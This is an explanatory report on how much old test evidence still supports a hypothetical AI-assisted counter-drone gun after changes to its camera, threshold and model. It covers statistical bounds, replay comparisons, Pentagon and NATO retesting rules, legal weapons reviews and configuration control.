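Drug regulators use the same shortcut for side effects that nobody observed in trials. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it also works for subgroups, such as patients of one age or sex. If only 40 of the gun's passes were at night, the bound for night passes is about 7 percent.

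The formula also assumes that the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one pass does not help predict the next. Suppose testers flew ten sorties of 30 passes each, with one helicopter and one kind of weather per sortie. If all the passes in a sortie always had the same result, the testers would have only ten independent results, and the bound would be 26 percent. Most test programmes probably fall between this extreme and full independence. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) offers conservative bounds for software when independence is in doubt.

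Even if the trials were independent, the 1 percent bound applies only to the tested baseline, which had the old camera, threshold and model. Analysts need a further argument to apply it to the gun now at the base.

### Comparing two versions on the same recordings

The lower threshold and the retrained model affect only the gun's software, so analysts can compare the old and new versions directly. In a paired replay, they feed the same recorded radar and camera data to both versions and count how often the recommendations differ. The Department of Defense manual lists a similar method, differential testing, which treats inconsistent outputs from similar implementations as signs of a fault. After an update, an inconsistency may also mean that the new version fixed a fault.

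The count limits how much worse the new version can be. Whenever the new version fails, either the old version would have failed on the same pass or the two versions disagree. The share of passes on which both fail cannot exceed the old failure rate, and the share on which only the new version fails cannot exceed the disagreement rate. Therefore:

new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + disagreement rate

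Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues (2019) use this limit in *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci*, which describes a system for checking each new version of a model. Analysts can count disagreements without knowing which version is right, so people need to label only the cases on which the versions differ. By a standard formula, measuring one model's accuracy to within a percentage point with 99.99 percent reliability takes more than 46,000 labelled examples. If an update changes no more than 10 percent of a model's predictions, about 2,200 labels are enough to measure the change in accuracy with the same precision.

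Suppose analysts replay 3,000 recorded passes by friendly aircraft, and the two versions of the gun's software never disagree. The old failure rate and the disagreement rate are both estimated from samples, so either upper bound could be too low. If analysts allow each bound a 2.5 percent chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is at most 5 percent. At this stricter level, the 300 trials give a bound of 1.22 percent on the old failure rate, and the 3,000 recordings give a bound of 0.12 percent on the disagreement rate. Adding the two bounds puts the new version's failure rate below about 1.35 percent, with 95 percent confidence.

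This total is somewhat pessimistic. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining conservative bounds like these makes the result even more conservative. Analysts can reduce the total slightly by dividing the 5 percent unequally, as long as they choose the division before seeing the results. Allowing 4.5 percent for the trials and 0.5 percent for the replay would give a total of about 1.2 percent. Replaying more recordings would barely lower the total, because nearly all of it comes from the 300 trials.

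A simpler calculation seems to give a much better result. Every recording shows a friendly aircraft, so the right answer is always not to fire. If the new version never recommends firing in 3,000 recordings, its failure rate is below about 0.1 percent. But that figure covers only how the software responds to recorded data, while the live trials also involved the display and the soldiers watching it. If the new software produces the same outputs as the old, just as quickly, the soldiers see what they would have seen before, so the evidence about how they respond still applies.

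Now suppose the two versions disagree on 60 of the 3,000 recordings. The upper bound on the disagreement rate rises to about 2.6 percent, and the total bound rises to about 3.8 percent. This treats every disagreement as a possible new failure, so the analysts should look at all 60. They might find 10 passes on which only the new version recommends firing and 50 on which only the old version does. The update would then have produced 40 fewer failures on these recordings. Since only the 10 negative flips can add failures, the total bound would fall to about 1.8 percent.

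However, those 50 passes would also reveal a problem with the old evidence. They amount to 1.7 percent of the recordings, which is above the 1.22 percent bound that the 300 trials seemed to establish for the old version. A likely explanation is that aircraft or weather at the base are harder for the gun than those on the range. In that case, the bound does not hold at the base even for the unaltered gun, and neither does any total that includes it.

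### What a replay can miss

A replay provides little evidence about current operations if the recordings come from different conditions. Salako and colleagues express a system's failure rate as the average of its failure rates on each type of input, weighted by how often that type occurs. The disagreement rate between two versions can be calculated the same way. Suppose the two versions disagree on 0.1 percent of daytime passes and 4 percent of night passes. If 5 percent of the recordings were made at night, the overall disagreement rate is about 0.3 percent. If the base then starts flying half its helicopters at night, the rate rises to about 2 percent, even though nobody has changed the software again.

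Analysts can use the same sum to make a test deliberately harsh. If they over-represent the types of input on which the system fails most, the measured failure rate will be higher than the rate in service. Salako and colleagues caution that this works only if the testers have correctly identified the hard types and reproduced them faithfully.

The recordings also have to include enough of the objects the claim is about. In an ordinary day's data, friendly helicopters might make up only 5 percent of the objects, or 150 of 3,000 recordings. If there were no disagreements, the upper bound on the disagreement rate would be 0.12 percent overall but 2.4 percent for friendly helicopters. Analysts therefore need to know which recordings show friendly aircraft, perhaps from the base's flight records, even though they can count disagreements without labels.

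The Department of Defense manual describes AI models as "often complex and stochastic", and a stochastic model can give different outputs for the same input. Suppose a language model at the hypothetical headquarters marks each intelligence report as urgent or routine, and changes its answer on 3 percent of repeat runs. Two identical copies would disagree on about 90 of 3,000 reports. The comparison bound would still hold, but random variation would make it larger. Testers would have to run each version several times on each report to find out how much of the disagreement the update caused.

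Replay is less informative when a system's actions determine what input it receives next. Suppose the gun's camera turned automatically towards whichever object scored highest. The recordings would show only where the old model had pointed the camera, so if the new model scored a different object highest, there would be no footage of it to replay. AI agents have this problem at almost every step. Richard and colleagues point out that each of an agent's outputs becomes its next input, which changes how repeated trials should be interpreted. If the new version of an agent queries a database that the old one never used, the recorded run contains no reply from that database. Testers can replay individual steps, but they need a simulation or a live trial to see what would happen after a different action.

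The gun's new camera is a more basic problem. Recordings from the old camera show how the new model handles the old camera's pictures, but not what the new camera would have recorded. Analysts could blur or recolour the recordings to imitate the new camera, but they could only reproduce differences they already know about. For a better comparison, they could mount both cameras side by side, record the same aircraft with each, and run the tested configuration on the old camera's pictures and the current configuration on the new camera's. The base's old camera failed, so someone would have to borrow a working one from another unit.

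All these methods depend on saved recordings. *Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020), an Institute for Defense Analyses study, recommends building data recorders into autonomous systems so that testers can use data from exercises and real missions. It also suggests fielding a system at first with only its least risky functions, while it computes what it would have done with the riskier ones. The same arrangement could let an updated classifier run beside the current one without affecting the system's behavior.

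### Giving old trials less weight

When analysts cannot compare the two configurations but think the old trials are still relevant, they can discount them. If each old trial is worth a fifth of a new one, the 300 trials count as 60, and the upper bound rises from 1 percent to about 4.9 percent. The table shows the effect of other weights. Its last column gives the number of clean trials with the altered gun needed to bring the bound back to 1 percent.

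| Weight of each old trial | Old trials count as | 95% upper bound | New clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 1.0% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 150 | 2.0% | 150 |
| 0.2 | 60 | 4.9% | 240 |
| 0.05 | 15 | 18% | 285 |
| 0 | 0 | None | 300 |

The weight is a judgement, because the 300 trials do not show whether a new camera should reduce their value by a tenth or by nine tenths. Discounting also treats the old trials as a smaller number of trials of the altered gun, when they were trials of a different gun. If the new camera causes the gun to recommend firing on one in ten helicopters, the 4.9 percent bound is wrong. A discounted bound therefore lacks the guarantee of the original 95 percent bound, and an assessor who reports it without the weight is hiding the most important assumption.

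Winkler, Smith and Fryback argue in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002) that "it is better to be candid than conservative" when there are no failures to count. They want assessors to state and use all of their prior beliefs, because a deliberately cautious figure can backfire when someone else uses it in a later calculation. An assessor who believes that the camera hardly matters should therefore not write down a weight of 0.2 to be safe. It would be more useful to give the commander the bound under several weights, with the reasons for preferring one.

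For some changes, the system's design justifies counting the old evidence in full. Salako and colleagues give the example of adding an independent safety monitor to an existing system. If the monitor can only prevent dangerous outcomes, the new system fails dangerously only where the old one did, so its rate of dangerous failures cannot be higher. Linking the gun to the base's flight schedule is a change of this type, because it makes the software withhold some recommendations but never add any. If that had been the only change, the 1 percent bound on recommendations to fire on friendly aircraft would have carried over in full, but the evidence about how many drones the gun stops would not have. Salako and colleagues still allow for some doubt, because such additions have occasionally made systems less safe.

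Littlewood and colleagues ask the assessor how reliable the old system was and how likely it is that the new one is no worse, instead of choosing a weight for the old evidence. In one example, the assessor is 99 percent sure that the old system failed on fewer than one demand in 1,000, and 90 percent sure that its replacement is at least as good. The researchers then calculate the highest average failure rate for the new system consistent with those beliefs.

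| Failure-free tests of the new system | Highest average failure rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 11% |
| 10 | 0.51% |
| 1,000 | 0.104% |
| 10,000 | 0.100% |

Without any tests, the assessor's remaining doubt includes the possibility that the replacement fails every time. Ten clean tests make that very unlikely, so the figure drops steeply. Further clean tests lower it slowly, and in this example no number of them can bring it below 0.1 percent.

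These figures do not apply to the gun, because its record is too short to justify such confidence in the old system. They are also averages over the assessor's beliefs, so they can't be compared with the 95 percent bounds. Still, the pattern suggests that a short trial with the altered gun would be more useful than arguing at length over whether the weight should be 0.2 or 0.3. Ten helicopter passes would probably expose a change that had gone badly wrong, though they could not show that the gun is safe.

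### Small updates that add up

A team that compares each release only with the previous one can approve every update and still end up far from the tested baseline. Suppose the gun receives ten updates, each changing the recommendation on 15 of the 3,000 recordings, or 0.5 percent. Any recording on which the tenth version differs from the baseline must have changed in at least one update, so the two can differ on at most 150 recordings, or 5 percent.

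The true figure may be lower, because later updates can change the same recordings again. If the same 15 recommendations flipped back and forth with each update, the tenth version would match the baseline. Readers of the ten separate reports cannot tell this case from a 5 percent change unless the reports list which recordings changed. Replaying the recordings once on the tenth version and comparing the results directly with the baseline gives the true figure.

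Automated checks can have the same weakness. Renggli and colleagues give the example of a rule that lets a new model change no more than 10 percent of the old model's predictions. The rule prevents sudden changes between successive versions, as they intend, but ten updates in a row could each change a different 10 percent, leaving none of the original predictions intact.

Comparing each release with the previous one still helps engineers find the update that caused a problem and shows what will be new to crews. Analysts also need to compare each release with the tested baseline, because the 300 trials are evidence about that version. As with the language models in Maven, they can do this only if someone has kept the baseline version or saved its outputs.

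The recordings also lose value with repeated use. If a contractor learns after each attempt whether the new version passed, the next version may fit those recordings better without being any better in the field. Guarding against this takes more recordings. Renggli and colleagues calculate that measuring accuracy to within one percentage point for 32 successive models takes about 63,000 labelled examples if the developers never see the results, and about 157,000 if they learn whether each model passed. Armed forces are unlikely to have that many recordings of friendly helicopters. It would be easier for them to withhold the results from the contractor and add new recordings regularly, which would also keep the set closer to current operations.

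## When the rules require new testing

Analysts will work out how much of the gun's old evidence is still valid only if somebody notices the changes and has a duty to act on them. In the United States, that duty comes mainly from two documents. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, covers weapons that select targets or help an operator select them. DoD Manual 5000.101, on operational testing of AI-enabled systems, also covers systems that are not weapons. International law adds a duty to review the legality of new weapons, which can include modified ones.

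Both US texts may soon change. In early June 2026, a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapon systems, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish version of a Bloomberg report. *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026) also reports that the memorandum orders an update to a department policy. The 90 days ended in early September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the update. If it hasn't, the 2023 text still applies. The manual, which took effect in December 2024, may change under the department's planned revision of its weapon test policies.

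A semi-autonomous weapon may find, identify and prioritise targets, but unlike an autonomous weapon, it engages only those that an operator has selected. The gun is semi-autonomous because the operator approves every shot. The directive's testing rules apply to both categories, but only some autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the definitions need an update because people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

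### Changes after operational testing

The directive replaced the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012). The two versions differ in how they treat a weapon that changes after its initial operational test.

| Subject | 2012 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Any further change to the system | Verification, validation and testing | "Appropriate" verification, validation and testing, with a role for the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation |
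| Software | Compulsory regression test | Tests by the "best-available" means and methods |
| New or revised operating state | Testing to characterise the new state | "Appropriate and tailored" testing, as the Director directs |
| Changed transitions between states | May require a new operational test of the whole system | The same |
| Monitoring for changes that call for more testing | No explicit requirement | A duty of the service that owns the weapon |
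| Senior approval of a modified version | No explicit test for when an earlier approval lapses | New approval if the version differs substantially and falls outside the earlier one |
| Legal review | Covers weapons, without mentioning modifications | Covers modifications explicitly |

Verification means checking that the system meets its specification, and validation means checking that it does the job its users need. Both versions require some of this work after any change, so read literally, they require it for the new camera, the lower threshold and the retrained model.

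The work has a narrower purpose, however, which is to ensure that "critical safety features" have not degraded. The 2023 glossary does not define that term. If the operator's approval is the gun's critical safety feature, a tester could confirm that the gun still cannot fire without it and stop there. If the ability to tell a helicopter from a drone also counts, the tester has to examine recognition again after all three changes. The second reading fits better because the directive elsewhere requires testing to give confidence that a weapon will avoid unintended engagements, which include using force against anything commanders did not mean to target.

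The 2023 text also gives testers more discretion. The department may have dropped the compulsory regression test to make room for simulation and other methods. The "best-available" method could well be better than repeating old tests, but it could also be much weaker, since a service short of money might have few methods available.

The Director's role is ambiguous too. The directive makes the services responsible for testing any changes after the initial operational test, whether or not the Pentagon oversees the programme. A programme office could still take the phrase "as directed by the DOT&E", at the start of the sentence on later changes, to mean that no testing is due until the Director orders it, but the services' responsibility makes that reading hard to defend. Without an order, though, the service decides for itself what testing is appropriate. According to Legis1, GAO found in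 June 2026 that staff cuts had limited the Director's capacity to oversee testing, so services will probably make this decision alone more often.

### Operating states and neural networks

The directive's most specific triggers depend on a weapon's operating states. The Department of Defense defines an operating state as "a variable or vector reflecting the status of the system". A state transition matrix describes how the system can move from one state to another.

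The gun might have five states: safe, searching, tracking, recommending and firing. Its matrix would have five rows and five columns, and each entry would show whether the gun can move directly from one state to another. The gun could go from tracking to recommending, but not directly from tracking to firing. If an integrator added an automatic mode that allowed the gun to go directly from tracking to firing, a tester comparing the old and new matrices would see the change immediately.

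This kind of change may become more common. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 to envisage systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them.

None of the gun's three changes alters the matrix. After retraining, the gun still moves from tracking to recommending, though different aircraft may now trigger that transition. In the invented comparison of the old and new models, the new model got wrong six helicopters that the old one had recognised. A tester looking only for new states and transitions would miss these errors.

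If the numbers inside the model instead counted as part of the system's status, as the broad definition allows, every retraining would create new states, but nobody could write out the matrix, let alone test each new state in it. A system described by just 20 on/off values already has about a million possible states, and its matrix would have about a trillion entries. A vision model calculates far more than 20 values for each picture.

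A rule based on operating states therefore suits the ordinary software that controls the gun's modes much better than it suits the classifier. The 2023 text reduces this problem slightly. The 2012 version required regression tests to identify new states and changes in the matrix, and the 2023 version replaces the second item with "other relevant changes". Worse recognition of helicopters could be a relevant change, but testers have to think to look for it.

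### Retraining and senior approval

Before the 2023 revision, Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, asked whether an autonomous weapon would need senior approval again after every software update and retraining. In *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, he warned that such a requirement could turn a formidable barrier into an insurmountable one. He wrote that, as of 2022, no part of the department had attempted the senior review.

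Allen proposed that the senior officials assess how a programme produces new training data and how it tests updates. Their approval would also list the new features that require another review. Routine retraining could then go ahead under the approved process, much as car makers update software under safety regulation.

The 2023 directive answers Allen's question only in part. A modified weapon needs new approval if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially enough from those of the approved version to put it outside the earlier approval. Retraining does not automatically require new approval. The directive does not define "substantially" or mention retraining in this provision, and it does not require an approval to list the changes that would end it. A working group can advise whether a weapon needs approval, but only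 when a service asks. Senior officials could still follow Allen's proposal by including such a list in an individual approval.

Even the word "algorithms" is open to interpretation. The Department of Defense manual defines an algorithm as a mathematical process that creates a model when run on data. By that definition, retraining the same network on new pictures changes the model but not the algorithm. The definition comes from a later document with a different purpose, so it does not settle what the directive means, but a service that wanted to avoid a second review could cite it. Avoiding review would be harder if the retraining added a new kind of target, because a changed target set is a separate ground for review.

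The gun needs no senior approval for its three changes because it is semi-autonomous. If an integrator let it fire without the operator's approval, it would become autonomous, but it might still be exempt from senior approval. The directive exempts operator-supervised weapons that defend occupied bases against sudden or massed attacks, if they target equipment rather than people. The exemption depends on how the service intends to use the weapon, not on how often it makes mistakes, so a supervised gun meant for drones would remain exempt even if retraining had made it more likely to fire on a crewed helicopter. Only the ordinary testing rules in the directive would address that danger.

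If the integrator also removed the operator's ability to intervene, the exemption would no longer apply. The gun would need approval before formal development and again before fielding, unless the Deputy Secretary of Defense waived the requirement for an urgent military need.

### Triggers that the programme manager sets

The Department of Defense manual covers changes more like those that integrators and maintainers make. Each programme's test strategy must identify performance measures that testers will need to re-evaluate as the system evolves, and the manual gives new sensors, new data and new data feeds as examples. The strategy must also include a monitoring plan to detect changes in design or environment that may call for more testing. Testers must support ways of returning a fielded system to an earlier version if its performance becomes a problem.

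The programme manager, the official who runs the acquisition, writes the criteria that trigger operational testing after fielding. This makes some sense, because the manager's staff know the system and a single threshold could hardly suit both a gun and a supply database. But the manager also has to keep to a budget and a schedule, and each trigger could add cost and delay. The manual sets no minimum criteria, so two programmes that make the same camera change may face different testing requirements.

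The wording of the criteria matters as much as their strictness. If a manager requires a test whenever a technician fits a different type of camera, staff can tell from the change itself whether a test is needed. A requirement to test whenever a change reduces accuracy would exclude harmless changes, but nobody can apply it without first measuring accuracy, which is most of the test.

The manual covers the retrained model more fully than the gun's other changes. Test plans must explain when, how and how often developers train models, identify the regression and validation testing this requires, and track versions of data and models. They must also identify how performance is changing and relate this to earlier testing. In effect, testers have to work out how much of the old evidence still applies, but the manual gives no method for this.

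The rules cover the new camera if the programme office regards it as a new sensor rather than a spare part. The lower threshold is the change most likely to be missed, because it is not a sensor, a feed or a model update. A monitoring plan can detect it only if somebody records the setting or notices the extra alarms.

The manual excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. It therefore would not require the hypothetical headquarters that summarises intelligence with a language model to retest its system. Directive 3000.09 would not require this either, because it covers only weapons. The department's general test policy might still apply to the summaries, but the requirements written for AI would not.

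### Approvals for counter-drone systems

On 28 September 2026, Hegseth signed a memo to speed up approvals for counter-drone systems, which would include the gun. The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty* reprints the Pentagon's announcement. Under the memo, the services will not repeat a weapons safety review for the same system, configuration and use "unless a material change creates a new risk".

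The gun's configuration has changed, so this rule should not prevent a new safety review. However, ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes the rule as applying to the same system and use, without mentioning configuration. Under that version, the gun could keep its old safety review until somebody identified a material change and a new risk. The wording may also have changed, since Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that Hegseth later issued a corrected copy.

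The directive requires some testing after a change to show whether safety has suffered, whereas the memo calls for another safety review only if the change creates a new risk. But nobody knows whether the retrained model poses a new risk to helicopters until someone has tested it on them.

The memo concerns safety reviews and other approvals, so it does not appear to remove the directive's separate requirement to test changes. It also requires approval authorities to use test results from other services to speed up decisions for commanders who face the same threat. This avoids needless repeat testing when the configurations match. But if another base wanted a gun with the new camera and the retrained model, the 300 trials would be as weak a basis for approving it there as they are at the first base.

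### British and NATO policy

JSP 936, the directive on dependable AI that the UK's Ministry of Defence issued in November 2024, puts into practice ethical principles the ministry adopted in 2022. The principle of reliability calls for regular review and testing of a system's performance, particularly as the system learns or when forces deploy it in a new context. NATO's 2021 principles of responsible use similarly call for testing and assurance throughout an AI application's life.

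These principles would cover the gun after all three changes, and regular testing could reveal a threshold change that nobody had recorded. But the principles do not specify how often to test or how large a change must be to require testing before use. A force that tested the gun every January would be reviewing it regularly. If it retrained the model in February, it could still use the retrained model for eleven months before the next test.

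### Legal reviews of modified weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war, requires member states that study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Only a handful of states are known to conduct such reviews. The United States has not joined the treaty, but it has long had its own review process, and Directive 3000.09 now requires legal reviews of modifications to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

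Article 36 does not define "new". States that conduct reviews generally count a weapon as new if a modification has changed its behaviour in a legally significant way. The International Committee of the Red Cross, a humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, takes a broader view and counts an existing weapon as new if its function has changed or if it was modified after passing a review.

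The gun's function is still to recommend targets. Under the narrower approach, lawyers would consider whether the gun had become more likely to recommend firing on something the law protects. The retrained model, the lower threshold, or a camera whose pictures cause the model to make errors could each have this effect. Under the Red Cross view, all three changes might require a review, although examining every replacement part would be impractical.

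Lawyers would also need different evidence than the testers did. Traditional weapons reviews concentrate on a weapon's inherent effects, such as whether it causes unnecessary suffering. When software helps to choose targets, reviewers must also consider the rules on targeting, including the duty to distinguish civilians from military targets. The gun's 300 trials used friendly aircraft. The law of war protects civilian helicopters but hardly regulates accidents involving a force's own aircraft. The gun's clean record was therefore only indirect evidence for a legal review, even before anyone changed the gun, and the lawyers would have wanted trials with civilian aircraft.

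Hegseth's memo gives lawyers about ten days to review a counter-drone weapon once they have the necessary information. According to ExecutiveGov, equipment that is not a weapon, such as a passive sensor, will not face extensive review. A camera is a passive sensor, so if the base submitted the new camera as a separate item, lawyers might barely review it, even though the gun uses its pictures to identify targets.

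### Weapons that learn after a review

The contractor finished retraining the gun's model before sending it to the base, so lawyers could have reviewed the new version before anyone loaded it. Lawyers have no such opportunity with a weapon that keeps learning in service. To approve it permanently, they would have to foresee what it might learn from any battlefield situation. This is probably impossible for most such weapons, so many legal scholars favour further reviews after deployment.

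Article 36 is meant to prevent the use of unlawful weapons, and a review after deployment may come too late to do that. If lawyers examine only what a weapon has already learned, it may have been acting for weeks in ways that nobody had reviewed. A series of reviews can satisfy the article only if each one covers the weapon's present behaviour and everything it could reasonably learn before the next review. States would therefore have to limit how much the weapon can learn between reviews.

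Suppose the gun adjusts its own model after each engagement, but its software lets it change at most 0.5 percent of its recommendations on a fixed set of recordings in any week. If the lawyers are satisfied that the gun would still be lawful whichever 5 percent changed, the next review is due within ten weeks. A limit on the total would not be enough to satisfy them, because the changes could all fall on civilian helicopters, which might make up less than 5 percent of the recordings. The lawyers would also need a much stricter limit for aircraft that the law protects.

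Some learning might not need a new legal review. If a gun learns to aim further ahead of a fast drone, it is getting better at what the lawyers approved. But if it learns to fire with civilians closer to the target than the lawyers had assumed, it has increased a legal risk and needs a new review, even if it now hits more drones. This distinction is reasonable, but deciding whether a new review is needed then requires testing whether the risk to civilians has increased, which the gun's success against drones will not show.

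Reviews also face practical obstacles. Reviewers need access to weapons that may be in combat, and they may be unable to find out why a model behaves as it does. If 200 guns each learn from their own engagements, the force will have 200 different weapons to review. Sending all the data to one developer, who retrains a single model and releases it after review, would avoid most of these problems, though the weapons would learn more slowly.

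### Monitoring after deployment

Rules that depend on monitoring have little effect if nobody does the monitoring. On 14 October 2026, GAO published a review of how the Pentagon applies its Responsible AI tenets, six priorities the department adopted in 2021 for developing and using AI. The department had reported 378 AI uses by February 2026, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*. For the review, GAO surveyed ten parts of the department about one selected use each, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026).

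Three of the ten officials who answered did not know whether their project would be continuously monitored after deployment. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, an NPR story, reports that six said their teams had identified risks in using the projects operationally. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets.

This sample is too small to support an estimate for the whole department. Even if GAO had drawn the ten projects at random, three out of ten would be compatible with a true share from about 7 to 65 percent. An official who doesn't know about monitoring may still work on a project that has a plan for it. Some of the projects were also at an early stage.

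The answers also don't prove that anyone broke a rule. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that the tenets come from a memo, not a binding department instruction. The Department of Defense manual does require a monitoring plan, but the projects GAO examined included agentic AI, and the manual doesn't cover systems built on language models. A "don't know" answer would be more worrying for an automatic target recogniser like the gun's, because the monitoring plan belongs in a test strategy that testers should have well before fielding.

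Programme managers may have trouble getting help with these duties. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. A council in which the services share advice on responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four parts of the department said more collaboration could have eased problems they faced in that period.

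GAO recommended that the Pentagon address the staff shortage and define the council's responsibilities and meeting schedule. A GAO representative told NPR that the Pentagon had agreed but had done neither by 22 October. These steps could make expert advice easier to get, but they wouldn't require a project to monitor its system after deployment.

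## Controlling changes and renewing the evidence

The hypothetical gun's model was retrained after the base complained that crews were missing a new kind of drone. A well-run programme turns such a complaint into a written change request that engineers and testers can track through to release. What the programme has recorded and saved largely determines how much of the old evidence they can keep and how easily they can replace the rest.

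### Recording what the gun consists of

Configuration control means keeping an up-to-date record of what a system consists of and requiring a named person or board to approve any change to the system. The request for a new model would go to the board with the reason for the change and a list of the guns affected.

The board's record lists the original camera and the tested threshold, but the gun has a different camera and a lower threshold. If the contractor retrains the model on pictures from the original camera, the retrained model may not suit the new camera. That camera may even be why the gun is missing drones. Before approving anything, the board should have a technician read the part numbers off the gun and export its settings.

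Software can do some of this automatically. Each time the gun starts, it could report its threshold, its firmware versions and a hash of the model file. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, so changing even one of the model's parameters would almost certainly change the hash. The report would show a new model or threshold at the next start-up, but it would show a new camera only if the camera identifies itself electronically. It would not show that a technician had mounted the camera two degrees off.

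To reproduce a model, the contractor needs not only its version number but also the exact training pictures and labels, the training program with its settings, and the parameters from which training started. If an employee corrects 400 wrong labels and trains again with the same program, the result is a different model. The Department of Defense manual on testing AI-enabled systems therefore requires programmes to document how they prepared their datasets and what limitations the data have.

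Storing all this is cheap. The main burden falls on technicians and engineers, who have to spend time filling in records that mostly help other people. A board also cannot control versions of a model that nobody has told it about, and the Pentagon's experience with such reporting is not encouraging. Porter and colleagues recount that its Joint Artificial Intelligence Center once asked acquisition programmes whether they involved AI. None said they did, although the centre's own count was several hundred. This happened in 2019 or earlier, and budgets or politics may have influenced what the programmes reported.

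### Information split between four groups

Even good records tend to be scattered. The table shows a typical division for a system like the gun.

| Group | Usually has | Often lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training pictures, earlier models, training settings | The camera and threshold on each fielded gun |
| Integrator | Interface specifications, code around the model | Training data, repair history |
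| Maintainer | Part numbers, repair history, current settings | Source code, test report |
| Tester | Trial conditions and results, withheld pictures | Knowledge of changes since the trials |

Contractors may treat training data and source code as trade secrets. Porter and colleagues report that proprietary concerns have already turned several otherwise transparent systems into black boxes for testers. They recommend that the Pentagon obtain rights to the decision-making software, its learning process and the data it generates. The Pentagon probably has the most bargaining power before it signs the contract, because afterwards only one company may be able to do the work.

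*Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (2024) argues that this separation between developers and government testers makes many test methods from AI research inadequate for defence programmes. For instance, testers cannot use a method that needs the training data if they cannot get those data.

The Pentagon's new guidance, *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), took effect on 8 September and addresses some of these gaps. It requires software teams to record the AI models, versions and significant datasets "used to generate or test software". If the contractor used a language model to write the code that crops the gun's pictures, the record should identify that model. Engineers could then find the affected code if the model turned out to repeat a particular mistake.

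This provision covers development tools and does not by itself track which version of the classifier is running on which gun. Other parts of the instruction are more useful for that purpose. They require a software bill of materials, which lists the components in each piece of software, and a verifiable history of how the software was built. They also require performance benchmarks that each AI-enabled capability must meet before deployment and that must be monitored while it is in use. For programmes on the department's preferred route for buying software, the instruction calls for enough data rights to maintain and modify the software in the long term.

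It is too early to know how well programmes will follow these rules. An inventory also describes the software as released, so the base would still need its own record of the threshold that a field engineer saved through a menu.

### Tracing the change through the assurance case

Once the configuration is settled, engineers can use change impact analysis to work out which parts of the system, and which claims in its assurance case, depend on the part they want to change. For the retrained model, an engineer lists everything that uses the model's scores, then everything that uses those things, and continues until each path reaches a claim or has no further dependents.

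| What the engineer checks | How retraining could affect it | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Claim about friendly aircraft | Helicopters may get different scores | Compare versions, then fly helicopters past the gun |
| Alarm threshold | Engineers chose it for the old model's scores | Recalculate it |
| Claim that crews notice wrong recommendations | The mistakes may follow a new pattern | Run a trial with crews |
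| Crew training notes | They describe the old model's faults | Rewrite them |
| Claim that recommendations appear within half a second | A larger network would take longer | Time it on the gun's own computer |
| Claims about radar range and where shots land | No path leads from the model to them | Keep the old evidence |

The threshold and the training notes both depend on assumptions about how the model behaves, but they are easy to overlook because neither is a claim about the model.

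Richard and colleagues suggest screening rules that determine which evidence remains valid after a declared update. For the gun, a rule might require reassessing the claim about friendly aircraft for any new model, however small the retraining. Such rules save time and make it harder for an engineer under pressure to justify skipping an inconvenient test.

Impact analysis works for hardware as well as software. If anyone had requested an analysis before the new camera was fitted, it would have shown that the camera affects the model's inputs. But impact analysis misses undeclared adjustments and any dependency the engineer does not know about. It also cannot predict what happens inside the model, so the table can show that helicopter scores may change but not by how much.

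The analysis might take an engineer a few days if the assurance case is current, and much longer if someone has to reconstruct the case first. The US Air Force's reprogramming engineers already do something similar for new radar signals. Their work shows that a military organisation can fit this kind of analysis into an urgent process, but it doesn't show how often the analysis misses something.

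### Automated tests and withheld pictures

The contractor now retrains the model and runs automated regression tests. A test program feeds the new model a fixed set of pictures, counts the errors in each class and rejects the model if it fails any criterion. If one criterion allows no more errors on friendly helicopters than the tested baseline made, the retrained model in the earlier hypothetical comparison would fail because of its six helicopter errors.

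The contractor adds more helicopter pictures to the training set and trains a second candidate, which gets all 50 helicopter test pictures right. Reuse has weakened those test pictures as evidence, so testers should also run the second candidate on pictures the contractor has never seen.

Suppose the base has only 600 pictures of the new drone, made up of 50 consecutive frames from each of 12 encounters. If testers withhold a random quarter of the pictures for testing, nearly every withheld picture will have a near-copy in the training set, and the model will look better than it is. They should instead withhold all the pictures from three encounters. The Department of Defense manual's ban on shared examples does not clearly rule out a random split, because consecutive frames are different pictures.

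The manual also says the withheld set should grow and become more comprehensive over time. For this gun, testers would need to add pictures from the new camera, since even a perfect result on the old camera's pictures would not show how the gun performs with the new one.

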